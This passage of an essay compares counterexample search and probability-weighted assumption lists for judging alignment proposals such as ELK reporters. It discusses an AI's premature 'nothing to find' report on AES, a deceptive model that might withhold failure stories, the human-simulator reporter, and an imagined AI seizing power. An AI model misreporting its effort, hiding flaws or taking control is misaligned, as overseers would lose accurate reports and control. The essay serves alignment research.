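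Many results had the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes at least this long". One implied that no algorithm for finding *k* people in a network who all know each other could do much better than trying every group of *k*. All these results lost their support at once. Fortnow stresses that their conclusions may still be true, but they now need another justification. Counting premises would have given poor warning, because each result could rest on a single, widely believed assumption, and all of them shared it.

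The refutation makes no difference to anyone solving such problems in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. ARC's breaker can similarly win even if a penalty fails only for predictors larger than anyone will build.

Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* there in 2026. He had drafted the note two years earlier to explain why people believed hypotheses like ETH. For each one, his first reason was that lots of people had worked on the problem, which he called "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". By the time he published the note, three of his four favourite hardness assumptions had turned out to be false and the fourth had been proved.

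One of the other two failures concerned the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. People believed that this took about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and that no algorithm could reduce the exponent. Anthropic's new algorithm takes about *n*^1.9992 steps, which saves about 1 percent for a million numbers, ignoring constant factors. The years of failed attempts correctly suggested that a much faster algorithm would be hard to find, and nobody has found one yet. But they were bad evidence for the exact claim that the exponent could not be reduced at all. The claim that a training strategy has no plausible failure story is equally exact, since one plausible story refutes it.

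### How much a failed search is worth

The evidence from a failed search depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose a scheme initially has an even chance of containing a flaw, and *d* is the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the scheme is flawed falls to

(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

| Chance that the search would find an existing flaw | Chance of a flaw after the search finds nothing |
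|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

The length of the search matters only through its effect on *d*. Two years of work by reviewers who all try the same few techniques could be less useful than a week with a better technique. Five independent searches, each with an even chance of finding a flaw if one exists, would reduce the chance of a flaw to 3 percent, but if all five looked in the same places, it would stay at 33 percent, the same as after one search.

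The searchers' expectations also matter, because decades without a counterexample are weak evidence that none exists if few people spent much of that time looking for one. In mid-May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The problem had stumped mathematicians for 80 years, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom credits the AI with "superhuman levels of patience" and a wide knowledge of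 techniques.

ARC's researchers do expect to find counterexamples, which makes their searches more informative, but there are very few of these researchers. Christiano noted in 2021 that hardly anyone in alignment worked this way, and in the 2022 contest ARC paid outsiders to propose strategies and did most of the breaking itself. If an entry had survived, the evidence for it would have been that a handful of people had failed to break it, whereas HAWK had faced a public review by specialists.

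Years are also a poor unit for measuring failed attacks now that AI systems can search so quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch half-jokes that after OpenAI found a faster way to multiply matrices, he would have started to suspect that it was the best possible if nobody had improved on it in 23 or 35 days. OpenAI then proved that it was optimal, so he didn't have to rely on that evidence.

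### AI systems as breakers

In early 2025, language models were still bad at finding counterexamples. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs from programming contests. For each program, a model had to produce a valid input that made the program give the wrong answer. A computer checked the input by comparing the program's output with a correct program's output. The researchers had removed programs they could break by trying random inputs for a minute.

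The best models broke fewer than 9 percent of the programs, although, judging by their contest ratings, they could solve up to 48 percent of the problems from scratch. Showing them a correct solution raised the best score only to 9.3 percent. At that time, using an AI as the breaker would have added little to a search by competent people.

Less than two years later, AI systems had weakened HAWK, refuted ETH and found the counterexample to ARC's conjecture about estimators. These were much harder targets than faulty contest programs. But published successes don't show how often similar attempts fail, so nobody can compare these results directly with the REFUTE scores. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still doubts that it will settle P versus NP on its own.

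An AI's failure to find a flaw can also be misleading. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, Claude said the task was impossible and that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend not to try when they think a problem is impossible. Claude then reorganised its search to look for new ideas, and found the improved attack after several more days and a few more encouraging messages. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, AES would have seemed to withstand the search, even though Claude had barely begun it.

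This problem could be worse in alignment, because the AI doing the search may be the kind of system the proposal is meant to control. A deceptive model could withhold a good failure story. Cryptographers can check an AI's attack by running it, but when the AI reports that it found nothing, they have to trust that it really tried.

### Attacks that anyone can run

The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version that the designers published as a challenge. Anyone can use the code to recover a key and sign a message with it. Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, so people had to check the reasoning instead. The model took about a week to find this attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Green warns that models are much better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones.

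A computer can check a proof such as the refutation of ETH, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found the formal statement correct, though its bound is slightly weaker than the one in the paper.

Researchers can't run an experiment to test a story about how a future AI might fail, and they usually have no theorem to check either. An AI that searches for counterexamples could quickly write many such stories, but people would then have to work out which ones to take seriously. AI therefore helps most with the parts of alignment that researchers have made precise, such as ARC's conjecture about estimators.

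Christiano did suggest a test that developers could run before using a method where failure would be catastrophic. They would change the training procedure in ways that seemed as bad as possible but still satisfied the assumptions of the safety argument, then test the resulting models extensively. A model that misbehaved would be a counterexample that others could reproduce. This resembles attacking the weakened version of HAWK, but cryptographers can calculate how the computation needed for an attack grows with the size of the key. Nobody has a comparable formula for predicting how a more capable model will behave from the failures of a smaller one.

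## What each method catches and misses

A fair comparison of the two methods has to apply both to the same proposal. The baseline strategy for the SmartVault is simple enough for this. In it, developers train a reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, then rely on its answers about plans that nobody understands.

### One proposal, judged both ways

An engineer who had never heard of the human simulator might list five premises. The probabilities here are invented.

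| Premise | Probability | What the breaker's story adds |
|---|---|---|
| People label the training cases correctly | 95% | Predictable mistakes favour the human simulator, but the strategy can fail without any |
| The predictor knows about any tampering that matters | 95% | Nothing, because the story needs this to be true |
| The reporter understands the questions | 95% | Nothing, for the same reason |
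| Honesty about easy questions carries over to hard ones | 80% | A rival reporter that does equally well in training and is wrong about hidden tampering |
| People ask the right questions and reject a plan if an answer is bad | 95% | Nothing |

If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is about 65 percent. The engineer was right to doubt the fourth premise most, since that is the one the breaker attacks. The search found a way for that premise to be false, not a premise missing from the list. This should make the engineer less confident in the 80 percent, but the story doesn't give a new figure. If the engineer guesses 40 percent, the probability that all five are true drops to about 33 percent.

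The second premise covers a failure that ARC's game leaves out, in which a thief fools the predictor as well as the people and the owner still loses the diamond. Leaving this out makes sense for research on honesty, but somebody deciding whether to trust a real vault would need the inventory, which lists this failure with a probability of 5 percent.

### Testing the claimed advantages

People who favour counterexample search say it exposes premises nobody had listed. The baseline strategy is weak evidence for this, but the attempts to repair it are better. One contest entry, from Sam Marks, used a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in it. The camera records the screen going up unless this happens between two frames. If the thief made ten attempts, the first taking one second and each of the others half as long as the one before, the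 tenth would take about two thousandths of a second. If that were the first attempt the camera missed, the direct translator would give nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". Marks therefore proposed penalising a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only a little.

Developers need a way to measure whether the predictor's state has changed "a little", and the most direct is to compare its internal numbers. The Alignment Research Center replied with a counterexample in which the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes a sentence but can completely change what it describes. Honest answers then jump as well, so the penalty for jumps falls on the direct translator. The proposal therefore depended on the predictor's internal numbers changing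 smoothly with the world. A list of its assumptions might well have included the premise that objects move smoothly. That premise is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the predictor's numbers change smoothly too.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* gives the breaker two jobs. The breaker can describe a plausible case in which a listed assumption is false, or one in which every listed assumption is true and the plan still fails. Only the second kind of case reveals a missing premise, and someone estimating how likely each listed assumption is will not be looking for it. But authors sometimes find important premises themselves, as the inventors of AI debate did with the need for good judges.

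Some failures need several conditions at once, and these can be easy to miss in a list that gives each condition its own line. Suppose a builder combines the penalty on complexity with the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. ARC's counterexample to this combination needs a predictor that is huge but has a short description. Large things usually take a long time to describe, but a predictor that simulates physics meets both conditions because a few laws govern every atom. If each condition had a 30 percent chance and they were independent, both would be present 9 percent of the time. If two-thirds of huge predictors had short descriptions, the figure would be 20 percent.

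A careful inventory could include this connection, because its author can estimate each premise's probability given the others. The baseline inventory needs the same care. A larger predictor is more likely to know about the tampering, but its knowledge may be harder to translate, so using one may make the second premise more likely and the fourth less likely. An engineer can allow for this in the arithmetic but has to notice it first, and describing a particular predictor makes it much easier to notice.

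In several cases, one story does defeat a whole family of proposals. In ARC's method, the breaker first attacks an entire category, and the builder adds details only if that attack fails. In *My research methodology*, Christiano attacks every method in which AI assistants help people evaluate plans. In his story, an AI finds its model of the physical world by testing many possible models on a lot of video. The search is far too large for the AI to repeat while answering a question, and it produces too many intermediate results to store, so the assistants can't divide the discovery into pieces for people to check. People have to use the model to stay competitive, even though they can't see what computers outside the camera's view are doing.

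The same counterexample applies whether the assistants debate each other or divide up the work, so nobody has to refute each version separately. But a broad counterexample may not defeat every version, so it is better treated as a test for each one. For example, obfuscated arguments looked like a problem for debate in general in 2020, but prover-estimator debate has since partly addressed them. An inventory of assumptions can also cover many proposals at once when they share a premise, just as many results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

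The last advantage of the search is that its result doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the premises. Suppose the engineer splits "honesty carries over" into four smaller premises and gives each 90 percent. Their product is 66 percent, although the engineer gave the undivided premise 80 percent and has learned nothing new. To stay consistent, the engineer would have to give each part about 94.6 percent, and few people would arrive at that number by asking themselves how sure they felt. Simply counting premises is worse, since the count rises from five to eight. The human simulator is an equally serious counterexample with either list.

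This is a good reason not to compare proposals by counting their assumptions, but a weaker objection to estimating probabilities carefully. Searching for counterexamples is also partly arbitrary, because two people can agree on every detail of a story about how a proposal fails and still disagree about whether it is plausible enough to refute the proposal.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes six reasons for adopting the worst-case standard, and they apply to different parts of the SmartVault.

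| Reason for assuming the worst | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Something is searching for your mistakes | The vault's search for highly rated plans |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | Perhaps the choice of reporter, but nobody knows |
| A solution to the hardest case also covers easier ones | ARC's research on training strategies |
| Work matters most in scenarios that are worse than you expect | The choice of what to study |
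| Many unlikely failures add up | Any vault that somebody actually builds |
| Plans usually go worse than people expect | The engineer's probabilities |

The risk that training produces a human simulator is easy to confuse with the risk that the vault's planning exploits a reporter's errors. If only 1 percent of training runs produced a human simulator, the risk of getting one would be 1 percent. But if a reporter is wrong about 1 percent of plans, and those plans produce excellent videos, a search through a million plans is likely to select one of them. An engineer can therefore reasonably use probabilities for what training will produce and the worst case for what the finished system will exploit.

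Showing that most possible reporters are bad also isn't enough, because the share of bad designs matters less than how people choose among them. A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could make money betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. Another correctly replied that this relies on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent for AI.

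The fourth reason concerns where effort helps most. On the S-shaped curve that Shlegeris uses, a little progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when that chance starts at 50 percent as when it starts at 99 percent. Optimists should therefore study scenarios that are worse than they expect, and pessimists should study better ones. This argument may justify years of work on the human simulator, but it gives no reason to think that outcome is more likely.

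The fifth reason favours a list. If a vault could fail in 100 independent ways, each with a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 percent. A breaker who stops after the first plausible story has refuted the strategy but hasn't identified the other 99 possible failures.

### Where the search falls short

A breaker can find only the failures that somebody thinks of, and the same is true of anyone who writes an inventory. Experts reviewing HAWK missed an attack that used familiar tools. Demski suggests keeping a growing list of types of counterexample, so that each new breaker starts with what earlier ones found. Inventories are slightly better at catching dull failures, such as labelling mistakes, because their writers usually go through a plan step by step. ARC had good reasons to set these mistakes aside, but a company building a vault would have to deal with them.

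The lack of probabilities is a more serious problem. If every proposal fails, a developer who has to use one of them learns nothing from the verdicts about which to choose. The breaker can reply that some proposals fail only in stranger worlds than others, and judges at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded prizes on roughly that basis. But ARC also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. A proposal whose only known counterexample is strange may also have more ordinary ones that nobody has found. An inventory of assumptions is better for choosing between proposals, even if its probability estimates are poor. If the same person estimates every proposal and is about equally overconfident each time, the ranking may still be right.

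Searching for counterexamples can at least show whether researchers are making progress on a problem. Christiano and colleagues first thought the hard part of ELK was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. Several of their penalties then seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem. By the end they weren't sure whether there was a fundamental difficulty or only many technical ones. A list of the baseline strategy's assumptions would have stayed the same throughout.

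Builder and breaker may also share an assumption that neither questions. One example is the rule that a strategy must be competitive, which ruled out the repair that used AI assistants. While both players accept the rule, neither has a reason to ask whether developers would pay more for safety. In an inventory, the rule can become a premise, such as "developers will accept six times the cost", and people can then argue about its probability. But an author who takes the rule for granted may not think to write it down.

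Teaching can spread such a frame. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth (2022), wants to help newcomers get past their first proposals faster. In the comments, Radford Neal argued that a newcomer who gets used to accepting a mentor's reasons for dismissing ideas is unlikely to find out if one of those reasons is wrong. He thought a dismissal was easier to question in a paper than in conversation with a mentor. Wentworth replied that he gives his students little feedback on their ideas and prefers them to look for the holes themselves, with their peers. Another researcher, Jan Kulveit, suspected that too many people had learned to imagine Yudkowsky's objections, which had pushed them towards a crude version of his way of thinking.

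A narrow game can also leave out most of a plan. Christiano and colleagues describe an imaginary AI called Cakey, which developers train to bake delicious cakes. Once it is clever enough, Cakey seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes ten out of ten. To get Cakey's skills without Cakey, they would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Search for instructions that would let people, with help from AI, bake cakes as good as Cakey's.
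2. Use a solution to ELK to translate whatever opaque model of the world those instructions contain.
3. Have people use the translation to score possible futures, for example by whether humans are safe and can still change their minds.
4. Train a new AI on those scores.

Christiano and colleagues think much of the difficulty lies in the second step, but they also say the fourth could produce an AI that behaves well only during training. A breaker who attacks reporters examines only the second step, and Demski warns that a solution to a sub-problem may not fit the plan it was meant for. An inventory of the whole plan would at least list the other three steps.

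### Must a strategy be robust?

Since one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, the search can also reject safeguards that would be useful together. A reader commenting on Wentworth's post worried that researchers drop ideas that lack a guarantee of success, even when nobody has shown that they must fail. If no idea comes with a guarantee, researchers will be left with only undeveloped ideas. The usual reply is that they can return to the rejected ideas when they need them, and ARC said that it would use its broken repairs together if it had to, but an idea is harder to return to when nobody has worked on it for years.

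Wentworth wrote that many people don't realise "on a gut level" that a strategy which isn't robust is certain to fail in practice. A new field always contains surprises, so a strategy that can't survive the first one will fail. In his view, a counterexample matters because of the other failures it suggests. Newcomers often object that a particular failure is unlikely, without asking how many similar failures would also defeat the strategy.

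Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, replied that it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments, and that the field dismisses useful ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons. He agreed that rewarding an AI for making its user smile was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but as far as he knew, nobody had given a clear, mechanistic reason why it had to. Wentworth answered that in such a young field nobody will prove beyond doubt that an idea works or fails. He said that most people should move on from an idea that looks unlikely to work, and that one or two can keep working on it in case everybody else is wrong.

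Wentworth is right that people should judge a counterexample by how widely it generalises. If a strategy fails whenever any of 20 independent surprises occurs, and each has a 10 percent chance, it succeeds only 12 percent of the time. But his reply to Pope weakens his original claim from "guaranteed to fail" to "unlikely to work". Deciding which ideas are too unlikely to pursue requires an estimate of probability, which a search for counterexamples doesn't provide. One counterexample also doesn't show that a strategy is fragile, because that requires showing that many ordinary surprises would have the same effect. Pope argues that people are often wrong about this until they run the experiment.

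### Playing the game with probabilities

Demski combines the methods by having the builder claim that a plan works with at least a certain probability, rather than that it always works. The breaker still looks for counterexamples. To dismiss one as too unlikely to matter, the builder has to state an assumption that makes it unlikely, and the breaker can then attack that assumption.

In Demski's example, a builder says that at least one of several coins will land heads, and a breaker answers that they might all land tails. With ten fair coins this happens about once in 1,000 tries, which may be too often if the stakes are high enough. With billions of coins the risk is negligible, but only if the coins are fair and independent, and a good breaker will question that assumption next. If there is one chance in 100,000 that somebody supplied coins with tails on both sides, the risk is at least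 one in 100,000 however many coins the builder adds.

For the baseline strategy, a round might go like this:

1. The builder claims that training will produce an honest reporter with a probability of at least 95 percent, and lists the assumptions behind the claim.
2. The breaker describes the human simulator.
3. The builder adds an assumption that this kind of training produces a human simulator in at most 2 percent of runs.
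4. The breaker challenges the figure, and the builder tests it.

If the true rate of human simulators were 2 percent, 150 independent runs would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing none, so 150 runs without one would be fair support for the new assumption. The worst-case standard doesn't allow the third step. Here that step adds an assumption to the inventory and ties it to the failure it is supposed to exclude. This largely answers Turner's objection that breakers treat an untested danger as settled, though a breaker can still object that the runs used smaller models or easier questions.

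The breaker can also ask about similar failures. A counterexample with a probability of one in 1,000 seems negligible, but if it suggests 50 others that are independent and equally likely, the chance that at least one occurs is about 5 percent. Demski wants the players to judge such failures as a group. He also thinks fiddly technical objections are a good sign for the plan, because a breaker who thought it was hopeless should have offered a broader counterexample if one was available.

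Even a strategy that survives a worst-case search will probably need an inventory of its assumptions afterwards. Christiano expects most alignment schemes to depend on quantities that somebody has to measure. For example, an argument on paper might show that the safe version of a task needs only a limited amount more resources than the unsafe one, but the difference between 1.01 times and 101 times the resources matters a great deal.

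Demski also suggests a way to give credit for backup arguments. A plan's safety margin is the number of its confident assumptions that can turn out false while still leaving a strong argument for safety. Suppose a plan has three assumptions and three separate arguments for safety, each using a different pair of the assumptions. If any one assumption is false, the argument from the other two still works. If any two are false, no argument is left, so the safety margin is one. A plan with a single argument that needs all of its assumptions has a margin of zero.

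Counting assumptions can favor the less safe of two plans. Suppose a plan is safe if at least one of three arguments works, and the arguments rely on assumptions A and B, A and C, and B and C. If each assumption independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, each argument has an 81 percent chance of working, and the chance that at least one works is 97.2 percent. A plan that used only the argument from A and B would have a shorter list of assumptions but be less safe.

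The benefit disappears if the arguments share an unlisted premise. Suppose developers train three reporters, one penalized for complexity, one for computation time and one for inconsistency, and reject a plan if any reporter mentions tampering. ARC's breaker attacked all three penalties by making the predictor very large, even though the penalties appear to rely on different things. Let D be the missing assumption that the predictor is not too large. If all three arguments need D, the safety margin is zero again, and if D has a 90 percent chance of being true, the 97.2 percent falls to 87.5 percent. A breaker who tried the same huge predictor against each reporter would quickly find D, which someone checking only the written list would never find.

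Demski warns that people can easily inflate a safety margin by accepting weaker arguments. A paper might report a margin of six when none of its arguments would convince a careful reader. He would be glad to see even one AI safety measure with a single confident argument that it is adequate, which would give the measure a margin of zero.
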